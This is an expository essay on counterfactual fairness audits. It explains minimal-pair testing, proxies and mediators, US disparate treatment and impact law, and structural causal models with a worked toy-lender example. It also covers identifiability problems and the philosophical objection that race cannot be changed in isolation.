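# Counterfactual fairness audits and the problem of correlated features

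## What a counterfactual audit tests

A counterfactual audit is a test for discrimination. The auditor takes an application for a job, a loan or a flat, changes the applicant's race or sex (or a detail that signals it), keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the decision changes. If a bank lends to a man and refuses a woman with the same income, debts and credit history, her sex looks like the reason. Researchers first ran these tests on people who sell and let homes, and later on car dealers and employers. They now also test credit-scoring software and large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

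The characteristic being tested is a protected attribute, meaning one, such as race or sex, that law or ethics forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Which attributes are protected depends on the decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from refusing people because they are unmarried or receive public assistance. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employers, covers neither characteristic, as a table of statutes in the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* shows.

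### The procedure

The auditor chooses an attribute and a cue for it, meaning a word, name, dialect or other detail in an application that signals group membership. The auditor then prepares two applications that match except for the cue, submits both and compares the decisions. If the applications are identical in every other detail, they form a minimal pair. One pair proves little, since an employer can lose an application by chance, so auditors send many pairs and compare how often applications with each version of the cue succeed. When they audit software, they often report the flip rate, the share of minimal pairs whose two members receive different decisions.

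The decision-maker's inputs determine how cleanly an auditor can change one attribute. A credit-scoring model, for example, takes in a database row, and one column may record race. The auditor can overwrite that entry and run the model again while keeping the rest of the row the same.

Résumés rarely state the applicant's race, so an auditor testing employers has to vary something that suggests it. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements under names such as Emily and Lakisha. But a name can convey more than race. *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the same textbook, discusses other interpretations of such experiments: employers may prefer familiar names or guess at the applicant's social class, and some may never notice the name.

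For a language model, the input is ordinary prose, and the auditor edits a word or two. In the test framework of *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), the two prompts in a pair differ only in the group they mention, such as gay men in one and straight men in the other. Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that such edits are less clean than overwriting a database entry. An auditor can switch a patient's gender by swapping the pronouns or by rewriting a line that states the gender outright, and a model may react differently to the two versions. Every such edit changes the wording along with the gender, so they call it a "compound treatment".

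The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered the method in the 1970s to study how minority home buyers and renters fared. In a landmark 1995 study, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers, in pairs that differed by race or sex, to bargain for new cars at about 150 dealerships. They picked testers aged 28 to 32 with similar schooling and average looks, dressed them alike, put them in similar rented cars and made them memorise a script. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Many later researchers replaced the testers with written applications.

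### Correlated features, proxies and mediators

Ayres and Siegelman took these steps because dress, schooling and manner differ between groups in the population. A correlated feature is any fact about an applicant that is distributed differently across groups, whatever the reason. Postcode is the usual example in lending. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) trace its link with race to segregation, and add that some employment sectors are mostly male or mostly female.

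A feature correlated with a protected attribute may or may not affect a decision. It serves as a proxy when it lets a decision-maker respond to the protected attribute without being told it. An employer who never asks about sex but marks down graduates of women's colleges is using the college as a proxy. Language models can do something similar with details in a text. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate generative models, lists names and hobbies among the details from which such models routinely infer protected attributes.

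A feature may also be a mediator, meaning that the protected attribute influences it and it influences the decision. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) give the example of criminal records in *Systemic Discrimination*. If the police discriminate, Black applicants will have more convictions on file than equally qualified white applicants. An employer who applies the same rule about convictions to everyone will then reject Black applicants more often, because race affected their records before they applied.

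The same feature can be both a mediator and a proxy. If estate agents steered a family to a neighbourhood because of race, the family's postcode is a mediator. A lender who wants to avoid Black borrowers can also use that postcode as a proxy for race. An auditor cannot distinguish the two cases using only the loan file.

### A lender that never uses race

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a rule that adds points for income and subtracts points for certain postcodes. The lender's files record race, but the rule doesn't use it. An auditor changes the race entry in every file and runs the rule again. No score changes, which the auditor could have predicted by reading the rule. Yet Black applicants in the lender's city earn less on average and are more likely to live in the penalized postcodes, so the lender approves a smaller share of them.

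There is no contradiction here, because the audit and the approval rates bear on different questions. With income and postcode held fixed, the question is whether this lender would have decided otherwise had the same file carried a different race. It would not. If income and postcode may move as well, the question becomes whether this applicant would have got the loan had he been white and had the income and address that being white would have brought him. Quite possibly he would. (Counterfactual fairness, the best-known formal criterion in this field, takes the wider view: the decision must stay the same had the attribute, and everything it causes, been different.)

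Holding the other features fixed is reasonable because it isolates the conduct of the lender, which did not segregate the city. Income also clearly affects whether people repay. But the postcode may be causing the harm, and an audit that holds it fixed cannot detect this. Another problem, raised by Popoola and Sheppard, is that changing race while keeping the postcode can produce a combination that is rare or absent in the real population.

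Letting income and address change along with race brings the test closer to what applicants experience. It also holds the lender responsible for differences that other people caused, some of which may be good reasons to refuse a loan. Unlike an audit that changes only the race entry in a database, this test requires a theory of how race affects income and address, because the auditor has to specify how much each would have changed.

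An audit's result can depend on whether it changes only the name or also the features correlated with it. In a 2024 draft of their paper, Bohren and colleagues report an experiment that made both comparisons with the same materials. They put distinctively male or female names on fictitious résumés and used a language model to generate a recommendation letter for each. The language of the men's and women's letters differed markedly. Real hiring managers then rated three sets of applications: male names with the men's letters, female names with the men's letters, and female names with the women's letters. When the letters were the same, the gaps in hiring and pay shrank and were not statistically significant. When each name came with its own letter, the managers were substantially more likely to hire the men and assigned them a wage 21% higher. An auditor who swapped only the names would have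 found no clear sign of bias. That would have been a fair finding about the managers, but it would have missed the disadvantage that the letters created for women. Because a language model wrote the letters and the managers were only giving ratings, the 21% does not estimate the gap in any actual labour market, but it shows how large a disparity can come through a feature that a minimal pair keeps constant.

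The same problem comes up with live testers. Ayres and Siegelman matched their testers' clothes and behaviour but not their accents. *Testing discrimination in practice* offers the defence that accent is part of what people understand race to be, so testers who disguised it would no longer be testing for race. But the same argument could apply to clothes, and if dealers discriminate partly by dress, dressing everyone alike hides some of the discrimination. The chapter's alternative is to let Black and white testers dress and bargain as they naturally would and record the raw price gap. It concludes that, of the two designs, "neither is 'better'". That conclusion is easier to accept for car sales, where nothing about a buyer justifies a higher price, than for hiring, where applicants differ in ways that matter to the job. The chapter concedes that a raw gap is less informative in hiring.

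Some auditors hold some correlated features fixed and let others vary. Popoola and Sheppard compare each borrower with a real one from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and similar finances. They hold features such as income, credit score, debt relative to income and length of employment fixed, and let address and place of education differ. They do not claim that the match shows what would have happened to the same person under another race. They fix a feature if it reflects the ability to repay, lenders may lawfully use it, and it is not a strong proxy for race. Applying these criteria takes a good deal of judgement. Income stays on the list because it bears on repayment, even though it can differ between racial groups, but a postcode with many past defaults also bears on repayment.

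*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that neutralises the proxies in a job application and checks whether the scoring software's use of them changed that applicant's result. The auditor doesn't need a causal model and only has to be able to submit applications to the software. Somebody must still decide which features are proxies, and that decision is most of the original problem.

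### Two legal complaints

American law has separate names for the two things that might be wrong with the lender. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, an older manual for US bank examiners, illustrates it with two couples whose credit reports both contain adverse entries. The lender discusses the entry with the white couple, learns that it is a mistake, and makes the loan. It refuses the minority couple without discussing theirs. Disparate treatment can be established without proof of prejudice. An auditor could not find this kind of discrimination by editing entries in a database, because it lies in the help that a loan officer chose to give.

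Disparate impact means a neutral practice that burdens one group more and lacks sufficient justification. The manual's example is a bank that makes no home loan below $60,000, which shuts out more minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. The bank may answer that the minimum is a business necessity, and may still lose if some other policy would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. (The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now holds that the credit statute does not authorise such claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), though workers can still bring them under Title VII, as Zheliabovskii notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026).)

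Testing a minimal pair resembles the reasoning in a disparate treatment case, where a court usually considers what the defendant would have done had the protected attribute been different and all other facts the same. The test is almost useless for detecting disparate impact, which results from neutral practices that by definition ignore the attribute.

The lender with the postcode rule may still have engaged in disparate treatment, however. The FDIC manual classes as disparate treatment the practice of redlining, which is giving people worse access to credit because of the race of an area's residents. If the lender picked its postcodes because of their residents' race, it has redlined, even though overwriting the race entry would not change its decisions.

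### Three claims an audit may support

Auditors and their readers draw conclusions of very different strength from the same comparison. The weakest conclusion is that this system responded to this cue. A well-run audit can establish that much if it includes enough pairs and the auditor has ruled out output changes that any edit would have caused, a condition that is easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues found that a language model changed its answers to medical questions almost as often when they paraphrased a sentence as when they swapped the patient's gender, so the swap alone was poor evidence that gender caused the changes.

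The claim that this system discriminates also requires that the cue affected its decisions by signalling the protected attribute, rather than by signalling class or being unfamiliar. The response must also be wrongful, which a count of flipped decisions cannot establish. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures sensitivity, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. It may be appropriate for a model to suggest different diagnoses for a man and a woman with the same symptoms, but not to offer them different interest rates when their finances are the same.

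A clean result on minimal pairs is far from enough to show that a system is fair, which is the hardest claim to support. *Testing discrimination in practice* treats most audits as tests of blindness, meaning whether a decision-maker directly uses the protected attribute, and warns against treating a pass on any fairness test as a certificate of fairness. The lender with the postcode rule would pass such a blindness test on every file it holds. A pass also covers only the step that the auditor tested. Lauren Rivera, who spent nine months inside the human resources department of an elite firm, described a hiring process with about nine stages, from recruitment events to the final deliberations, and an audit of résumé screening covers only one of them.

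## Counterfactual fairness in causal models

An auditor of the lender with the postcode rule needs a theory of how race affects income and address before letting them change along with race. Most researchers write this theory as a structural causal model, a format that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has observable variables and background variables. The observable variables are recorded facts, such as race, postcode and income. The background variables are everything else that affects those facts, such as family savings or luck, and nothing in the model causes them. A structural equation gives each observable variable's value as a function of its direct causes and its background variable. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph. Any variable that can be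 reached from race by following the arrows is a descendant of race.

A toy model of the lender needs only three equations. Let A be 1 for applicants from the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The lender rates postcodes on one index, P, and incomes on another, I, and adds the two to get a score, S:

P = U_P − 10A,  I = U_I − 5A,  S = P + I

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 108. U_P and U_I are the background variables. Under the model, belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers a person's postcode index by 10 points and their income index by 5. Both indices are mediators. A does not appear in the equation for S because the lender never looks at race.

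The equations run in one direction only. If an applicant moves house, P changes and A stays as it was. To model a change of this kind, known as an intervention, the auditor replaces one equation with a fixed value, leaves the others alone and recalculates. (Some critics deny that race can be a variable in such a model at all.)

### The 2017 definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used these models to define the criterion that gave their paper its name. They wrote it for a prediction, but it carries over to a decision D. Let D(a) be the decision a person would have received had the attribute been a, with everything downstream recalculated, and let X be the other facts on file. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for all facts x, every attribute value a, every alternative a′ and every possible decision d,

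Pr(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = Pr(D(a′) = d | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the equation concern the same person, with facts x and attribute a. The left side is the probability of decision d given the person's actual attribute, and the right side is the probability of d had that attribute been a′. The definition uses probabilities because the facts on file may fit several values of the person's background variables.

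It follows that any decision that depends only on non-descendants of the attribute is counterfactually fair, because changing the attribute can affect only its descendants. Background variables are non-descendants, so a lender could safely use U_P and U_I if it could work them out.

That condition is hard to meet, and Kusner and colleagues describe three ways of acting on the lemma, each with stronger assumptions than the last. An analyst can use only observable non-descendants of the protected attribute, though for race or sex there may be hardly any. The analyst can also postulate a hidden trait that influences the observable facts alongside race, estimate it for each person and base predictions on the estimate. Or, as in the lender model, the analyst can assume that every observable variable equals some function of its causes plus an error term, and base predictions on the error terms.

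"Counterfactual Fairness" tests the idea on survey data about 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting their first-year grades. The paper assumes that race and sex bias both entrance-exam scores and earlier grades, so its fair models could use neither directly. One fair model estimated a hidden trait called knowledge, and another used error terms. They were only slightly less accurate than a model that used everything, including race and sex, with typical prediction errors of 0.929 and 0.918, respectively, against 0.873. However, the fairness test simulated the counterfactual students from one of the paper's own causal models. It could show that the ordinary models were unfair if that causal model was right, but it could not test whether it was.

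The lemma's condition is sufficient for counterfactual fairness but not necessary. In another of the paper's examples, a car insurer tries to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, fitting the formula to both colour and race subtracts the part of the colour preference that race explains, which leaves only aggressiveness. That formula is counterfactually fair even though it uses race, while the formula that ignores race is not.

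### One applicant, several answers

An applicant to the toy lender has A = 1, P = 40 and I = 55. His score is 95 and the lender refuses him. To work out what would have happened if A had been 0, the auditor follows three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the background variables from the file. Since 40 = U_P − 10, U_P is 50. Since 55 = U_I − 5, U_I is 60.
2. Set A to 0 and leave the other equations as they are.
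3. Recalculate. P becomes 50, I becomes 60 and S becomes 110.

The lender would have approved him, so the refusal is not counterfactually fair. The same is true of every member of his group who scores between 93 and 107.

An auditor who changes only the race entry gets a score of 95 again and sees no sign of discrimination. Another auditor might accept income as a legitimate basis for lending, whatever produced the income gap, and object only to the effect of race through the postcode. In that case P rises to 50, I stays at 55, and the score is 105. The lender still refuses the loan, so the auditor finds nothing wrong with the decision. Changing only the income path gives a score of 100, and the lender refuses again. The two penalties together lost this applicant the loan, but an auditor who tests the paths one at a time would find no discrimination through either.

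The lender could fix the problem by scoring people on U_P + U_I, which can be calculated from the file as P + I + 15A. This adds 15 points for every member of the disadvantaged group, so our applicant would get his loan. But if the simpler audit changes his A to 0 while holding P and I fixed, his score drops from 110 to 95 and the approval becomes a refusal. The repaired lender therefore fails this audit despite satisfying counterfactual fairness, while the original lender passes despite violating it. Kusner and colleagues explain in their supplement that two people who share the same facts but differ in race must have different background variables, so comparing them is not the same as comparing one person across two worlds. The repair also creates a legal difficulty, because a white applicant refused at 95 could point to a Black applicant with an otherwise identical file who got the loan,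 which looks like disparate treatment.

### Total, direct, indirect and path-specific effects

The different answers have standard names. M stands for the mediators, here P and I. S(a, M(a′)) is the score when the attribute is a but the mediators take the values they would have had if the attribute were a′. For our applicant, a is 1 and a′ is 0.

| Effect of changing a to a′ | Formula | Change in score | Decision |
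|---|---|---|---|
| Total | S(a′) − S(a) | +15 | approved |
| Direct | S(a′, M(a)) − S(a) | 0 | refused |
| Indirect | S(a, M(a′)) − S(a) | +15 | approved |
| Path-specific, postcode only | S(a, P(a′), I(a)) − S(a) | +10 | refused |
| Path-specific, income only | S(a, P(a), I(a′)) − S(a) | +5 | refused |

The effect for a whole group is the average effect on the decision, coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, across everyone in it. For example, the direct effect for people with A = a is E[D(a′, M(a)) − D(a) | A = a], where E denotes an average. Unlike the effects on the score (10 + 5 = 15), the effects on the decision do not add up, because the cut-off makes the decision jump between 0 and 1. There may therefore be no good answer to how much of the discrimination ran through the postcode.

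*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) also uses a spurious effect, E[D(a) | A = a′] − E[D(a) | A = a], which is the gap that would remain between two groups if everyone had the same attribute value. This gap comes from common causes of the attribute and the outcome, not from any path out of the attribute. The paper's example is birthplace, which in a segregated country is correlated with race and may also affect how a court treats a defendant. The raw gap in outcomes between two groups splits exactly into direct, indirect and spurious parts if the direct effect is taken in the reverse direction.

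Path-specific effects sometimes require a variable to take two values at once. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from college admissions. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects test scores both through an applicant's preparation and directly, for instance through access to test coaching. Suppose the college regards preparation as a fair basis for admission and coaching as an unfair one. To isolate coaching, the analyst calculates the test score from the opportunity the applicant would have had under another race and the preparation that resulted from their actual opportunity. No actual student could have had that combination, so the score is well defined only within the model.

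Someone also has to decide which paths are unfair, because the equations don't determine this. Kusner and colleagues discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate, largely because they applied to more competitive courses. They argue that the path through course choice is acceptable if applicants chose freely. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from the less competitive subjects would count the path as unfair and reach a different verdict from the same data.

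### What the auditor needs to know

The toy example included its equations, but a real auditor must estimate them from loan files. An effect is identified if the data and the auditor's assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. If an effect is not identified, collecting more files of the same sort will not determine its value.

The auditor first needs to know the causal graph, which data alone rarely determine. If three variables are linked in a row, the same correlations can arise whether the first causes the second and the second causes the third, the causation runs the other way, or the middle one causes both of its neighbours. With ten variables, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*).

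There must also be no hidden confounding, meaning no unrecorded common cause of the attribute and the decision, or of a mediator and the decision. Suppose loan officers can see an applicant's savings but the files omit them. Savings help people live in better postcodes and get loans. An analyst working from the files would attribute some of the savings' effect to the postcode.

With a known graph and no hidden confounding, the main ingredient of the direct effect becomes something an auditor can calculate from records:

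E[D(a′, M(a)) | A = a] = Σₘ E[D | A = a′, M = m] × Pr(M = m | A = a)

The formula averages the rates at which members of group a′ got the loan at each combination of mediators, weighting each combination by its frequency in group a. This works only with overlap, which means that both groups have members at every combination held fixed, so Pr(A = 1 | M = m) lies strictly between 0 and 1. If an employer's files contain graduates of a women's college, no man in the files went there, so there are no men's outcomes to average for that combination. A heavily segregated postcode causes nearly the same problem, because it may have only two or three white applicants, and the whole estimate then depends on how the lender happened to treat them. Adding more features to make the comparison fairer usually makes overlap worse, because the features together come closer to revealing the group.

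An auditor who can run the lender's software avoids part of this problem, because the software will score any combination of features the auditor enters. But if the developers trained it on past loans, its score for a combination that never occurred in those loans is an extrapolation. The auditor still needs overlap in the records to estimate how race affects postcode and income.

### The same person in another world

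A known causal graph, no hidden confounding and perfect overlap are not enough to identify counterfactual fairness for an individual. An experiment can measure average outcomes under an intervention, but fairness to a person depends on what would have happened to that person, given the facts observed about them, if an attribute had been different. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) treats this as a separate and more demanding identification problem.

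Suppose the toy lender's postcode index averages 35 in the disadvantaged group and 45 in the rest of the population, with the same spread in both. Our applicant, at 40, is 5 points above his group's average. The equation P = U_P − 10A implies that he would also have been 5 points above the other group's average, at 50. But the data fit equally well with a model in which a person's standing under one race does not predict his standing under another. His expected index would then be 45 and, with income at 60, his expected score would be 105, below the bar of 108. If the index is normally distributed and ρ is the correlation between a person's actual and counterfactual index, his expected counterfactual index is 45 + 5ρ, and his expected score reaches the bar only if ρ is at least 0.6. No study can measure ρ, because each person's index is observed under only one race.

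An analyst can avoid this problem by making assumptions about the mechanisms. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) divides earlier work into two strategies. One restricts the graph to identify particular effects, and the other restricts the form of the equations to identify outcomes. *CAFE* (2026) takes the second approach and proves that if every equation adds its background variable to a function of the causes, as in the toy model, then under mild further conditions each individual's counterfactual has a single value. Additive models that fit the same data can differ only by constants, which cancel. If the auditor had written P = 7 + U_P − 10A, the applicant's U_P would have been 43 instead of 50, but his index with A = 0 would still have been 50. However, the proof assumes additivity, and that assumption is what fixes ρ at 1.

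Another approach changes what the counterfactual means. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, consider students whose coursework reflects ability, gender and passing events such as a noisy neighbour. They hold the student's ability fixed, switch the gender and draw new passing events. Under that reading, and given their graph, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a purely statistical condition, that men and women of the same ability have the same distribution of predicted grades. Their correction ranks each student among others of the same gender and ability, then assigns the average of the two genders' grades at that rank. The guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving it takes about eight times as many records. The method sorts students into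 bands of ability, so the overlap problem recurs if one gender is scarce or the bands are narrow, because some bands may then contain no students of one gender.

It also makes the strong assumption that the analyst already has a formula for calculating ability exactly from gender and coursework. If the analyst mistakes the effect of past bias for low ability, the correction will preserve the bias.

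### Working with a partly known graph

Several recent papers examine how much an auditor can do without the full graph. The lemma about non-descendants still applies in part. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) includes, as Valério and colleagues summarise it, a graphical test for identifying features that cannot be descendants of the attribute, even when the directions of some arrows are unknown. A predictor that uses only those features is fair whichever way the arrows point. This helps a developer who is willing to discard the other features, but it is less useful to an auditor judging a system that already uses them.

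Valério and colleagues address the auditor's problem by repeating the audit under many graphs. They resample the data, run an algorithm that searches for graphs consistent with each sample, and calculate each person's counterfactual under every graph the algorithm finds. The analyst can rule out arrows in advance, for instance by specifying that income cannot cause race. The audit then reports a range of flip rates instead of the single rate a conventional audit gives.

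Their experiment on artificial data shows how much one arrow in the causal graph can change the estimate. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on two features that might depend on the attribute. When they assumed only that the attribute came before both features, about 58% of the people with negative predictions would have had positive ones under the other attribute value, with an interval from 50% to 67%. When they instead forbade the arrow from the attribute to the first feature, the figure fell to 0.4%, with an interval from 0 to 7%, even though the classifier and the records were the same. Both intervals measure only the disagreement among the graphs that the analyst allowed, though they would look respectable in an audit report.

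They then turned to COMPAS, a collection of court records from Broward County, Florida, named after a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. They trained their own classifiers on the records and left race out. They estimated that, of the white defendants whom logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, about 27% (interval 25% to 29%) would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black. The estimate assumes that race, age and sex come before everything else on file and that there are no hidden variables.

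Rho and colleagues dropped that assumption and reached a very different result from the same source. They audited the commercial score itself and allowed for unmeasured common causes. Using a graph-search algorithm and some background knowledge, they obtained a graph with no path of arrows from race to the score. On that graph, the score satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race because changing race would not change the score. Yet they estimated the spurious effect of race on the chance of a high score at 23 to 28 percentage points. They argue that this effect should still count as unfair because unrecorded factors, such as the defendant's home address, may explain it.

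The two studies examined different systems, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But on whether race affects risk scores in Broward County, one team's answer is yes, through the criminal record, while the other's is no, though something correlated with race does. The difference comes mostly from which causal relationships each team allowed in its model. Allowing for hidden causes also made some of the intervals too wide to be of much use. For example, the direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score could be anywhere from a fall of 24 percentage points to no change.

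A third option is to settle for a weaker kind of fairness. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, sorts variables into clusters, so that the analyst needs to know the arrows between clusters but not those inside them. The method assesses interventional fairness, which compares the predictions if everyone had one attribute value with the predictions if everyone had another, while holding fixed any features the analyst considers legitimate (in Chikahara's example, strength test results for a physically demanding job). Such group comparisons are identifiable from much less knowledge than individual ones, although the method still assumes no hidden confounding. Kusner and colleagues rejected a similar criterion in 2017 because strong discrimination against half the members of a group and in favour of the other half could cancel out on average.

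### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to a simpler criterion, demographic parity, which requires that each group receive each decision at the same rate. Anyone with the decisions and a record of group membership can check demographic parity without a causal model.

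The first half of their argument starts from a counterfactually fair system, whose decisions in effect depend only on background variables. If those variables have the same distribution in every group, so do the decisions, and parity follows. For example, if U_P and U_I have the same distribution in both groups, the repaired lender approves the same share of each. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity, treat its output as the hidden background variable, and define a new predictor that reports that variable. Changing the attribute no longer changes the prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

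Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest setting, where nothing confounds the attribute and the predictor works only from background variables, but not in general. Silva also argues that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, and gives a counterexample. Suppose a test score follows a bell curve in each of two groups, and the predictor reports how many standard deviations a person is above or below the group's average. Both groups then have identical distributions of predictions, so parity holds. But the predictor is counterfactually fair if the correlation between a person's scores in the two worlds, the same unmeasurable ρ as before, is 1, and generally not if it is lower. Silva attributes the error to Rosenblatt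 and Witter treating a mathematical construct as a real cause.

Silva is right about the mathematics, since parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness under a causal model fixed in advance. Rosenblatt and Witter say nearly as much themselves. They cite a theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues to that effect and explain that their own result covers the case where they can "build a causal model of our choice". That case matters for auditing because a company that may choose its own causal model can make any system with equal approval rates counterfactually fair on paper. A certificate of counterfactual fairness is therefore only as credible as the independent support for the model behind it.

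Parity is also too weak a requirement in some cases. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that meets its target for women by admitting only those who faced the fewest barriers. The admission rates match, but the women who faced the most barriers are no better off. In other cases parity is too strong. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, the original definition of counterfactual fairness implies parity at Berkeley as well, so the university would fail if women's overall admission rate was lower, even if every department treated men and women alike. Avoiding that result requires the path-specific version, and therefore a judgement about whether applicants chose their course freely.

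In Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments, two simple methods for achieving parity also beat three published algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects that they judged the definition by causal models that may have been wrong. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it is less reassuring for people who have to use the algorithms, since their causal models may be wrong too.

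### Policies that nobody would choose

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection, about what happens when an institution uses causal fairness as a rule for making decisions. In their example, college officials all want more of their students to graduate but differ in how much weight, if any, they give to racial diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another feasible policy that every official prefers. The paper proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants that meets some mild technical conditions, any policy satisfying counterfactual or path-specific fairness is dominated in this sense. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could have had both more graduates and more diversity by dropping the fairness constraint.

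In that simulation, the constraint forced the college to admit applicants by lottery. If admission depends only on race and test score, some combination of the two gives the best chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance across all the scores applicants with that combination might have had under another race. No chance in that average can be higher than the best one, so every one must equal it. If any score could have turned into any other, the same reasoning applies to everyone, and the college must admit all applicants with equal probability. If the college also considered age, which race does not influence, it could select by age but by nothing else.

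The toy lender is an exception because changing race shifts everyone's score by the same constant. A rule is then counterfactually fair if its cut-offs for the two groups differ by that constant. Here the cut-offs would be 108 and 93, making the rule equivalent to the repaired lender's. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard constant shifts as unusual, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. That seems right, so simple worked examples like this one make counterfactual fairness look easier to achieve than it is.

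Silva answers part of the objection by distinguishing predictions from decisions. The 2017 definition constrains predictions, and an institution can weigh other things, such as diversity, when it makes decisions. This distinction does not resolve the lottery problem, because the averaging argument applies equally to a predicted grade and a chance of admission. The result about dominated policies also depends on whose preferences count. The officials in the theorem do not include anyone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect admissions, whatever the effect on graduation rates. Still, if almost every policy a sensible institution would choose violates counterfactual fairness, a violation is weak evidence that an institution has done something wrong.

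Silva also considers a case where prejudice in the community makes a business more likely to fail because of its owner's ethnic background. A counterfactually fair prediction gives weight to how the business would have done without the prejudice, but the owner has to repay the loan in the world as it is, so approving it may not help the owner. Silva answers that the borrower need not carry the whole risk, and that public or charitable funds, or tax incentives for banks, could cover some of it. In the toy example, the repaired lender approves an applicant on a score of 110 when his income index is still 55, and somebody has to bear the cost if he cannot pay.

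## Whether race or sex can be changed on its own

When an auditor sets A to 0 for the toy lender's applicant, the result is supposed to describe the same man, but white. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny that there is any such man, because they think a person's race or sex could not have been different while the rest of the person stayed the same. Their objection applies even if the equations are easy to estimate.

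Suppose an auditor has a résumé with the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C. The auditor makes a minimal pair by changing only the name, from Jamal to Greg. It isn't obvious that the second résumé belongs to a white man, since most Howard graduates are Black, presumably including most of those called Greg. It also isn't obvious whether the auditor should have changed the university too. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the name Jamal and Howard University to introduce this dispute.

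### No otherwise identical person

Statisticians had an earlier worry, which Donald Rubin and Paul Holland put as "no causation without manipulation". On their view a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, happen to a person at a given moment, and nobody can assign a race to an adult. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks that this debate misses the point, because practical limits have workarounds. In the 1984 television sketch that gave her article its title, Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat him as a white man. A matched pair of résumés does much the same on paper. Her objection concerns what such tests have to assume that race is. It can be set out in steps:

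1. On the counterfactual model, an employer discriminates by race if he would have treated an otherwise identical applicant of another race better.
2. Two applicants can be otherwise identical only if changing race leaves everything else that matters about an applicant as it was.
3. Race is a social category. Slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity produced it, and social relations and meanings make up what it is to be Black or white.
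4. Those meanings shape how people interpret an applicant's other traits, so a change of race changes the other traits as well.
5. Therefore no otherwise identical applicant exists, and the model has nothing to compare.

Anyone who rejects the third step can reject the conclusion. If race is only skin colour, ancestry or a type of name, an auditor can change it on its own. Kohler-Hausmann replies that the auditor has then changed only a sign of race, and that most academics and judges say they accept the third step.

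She illustrates the point with an imaginary island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement when a Royal approaches. A visiting anthropologist might ask whether people would have stayed on the pavement if a Royal had lacked a cape and everything else had been the same. But removing the cape changes much else, because passers-by no longer see a Royal. To explain why they step aside, the anthropologist has to find out what it means to be a Royal on the island.

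Kohler-Hausmann's other argument is about the word "discrimination". She classes it as a thick ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a word that both describes and judges an act. "Cowardly" is thick, whereas "bad" is thin because it judges an act without describing it. If "discriminatory" is thick too, a difference in callbacks cannot establish discrimination by itself, however well an auditor measures it. She defines an action as discriminatory when it acts on or reproduces some aspect of the social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires an account of the category and a theory of fair treatment, both of which she deliberately leaves for other work.

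She still thinks audits can produce good evidence of discrimination, because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response whatever their group. She could therefore accept the Howard test with only the name changed, provided the auditor will defend the claim that employers owe Black and white Howard graduates equal treatment. A gap in callbacks would show that the employer had broken that rule, but it would not measure the effect of race alone. So although she thinks the whole model is wrong, auditors could keep sending exactly the same résumés.

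Lawyers often say that race causes disparate treatment, whereas disparate impact comes from something else that is merely correlated with race. Kohler-Hausmann argues that anyone who accepts the third step must reject this distinction, because many of the things correlated with race are part of what race is.

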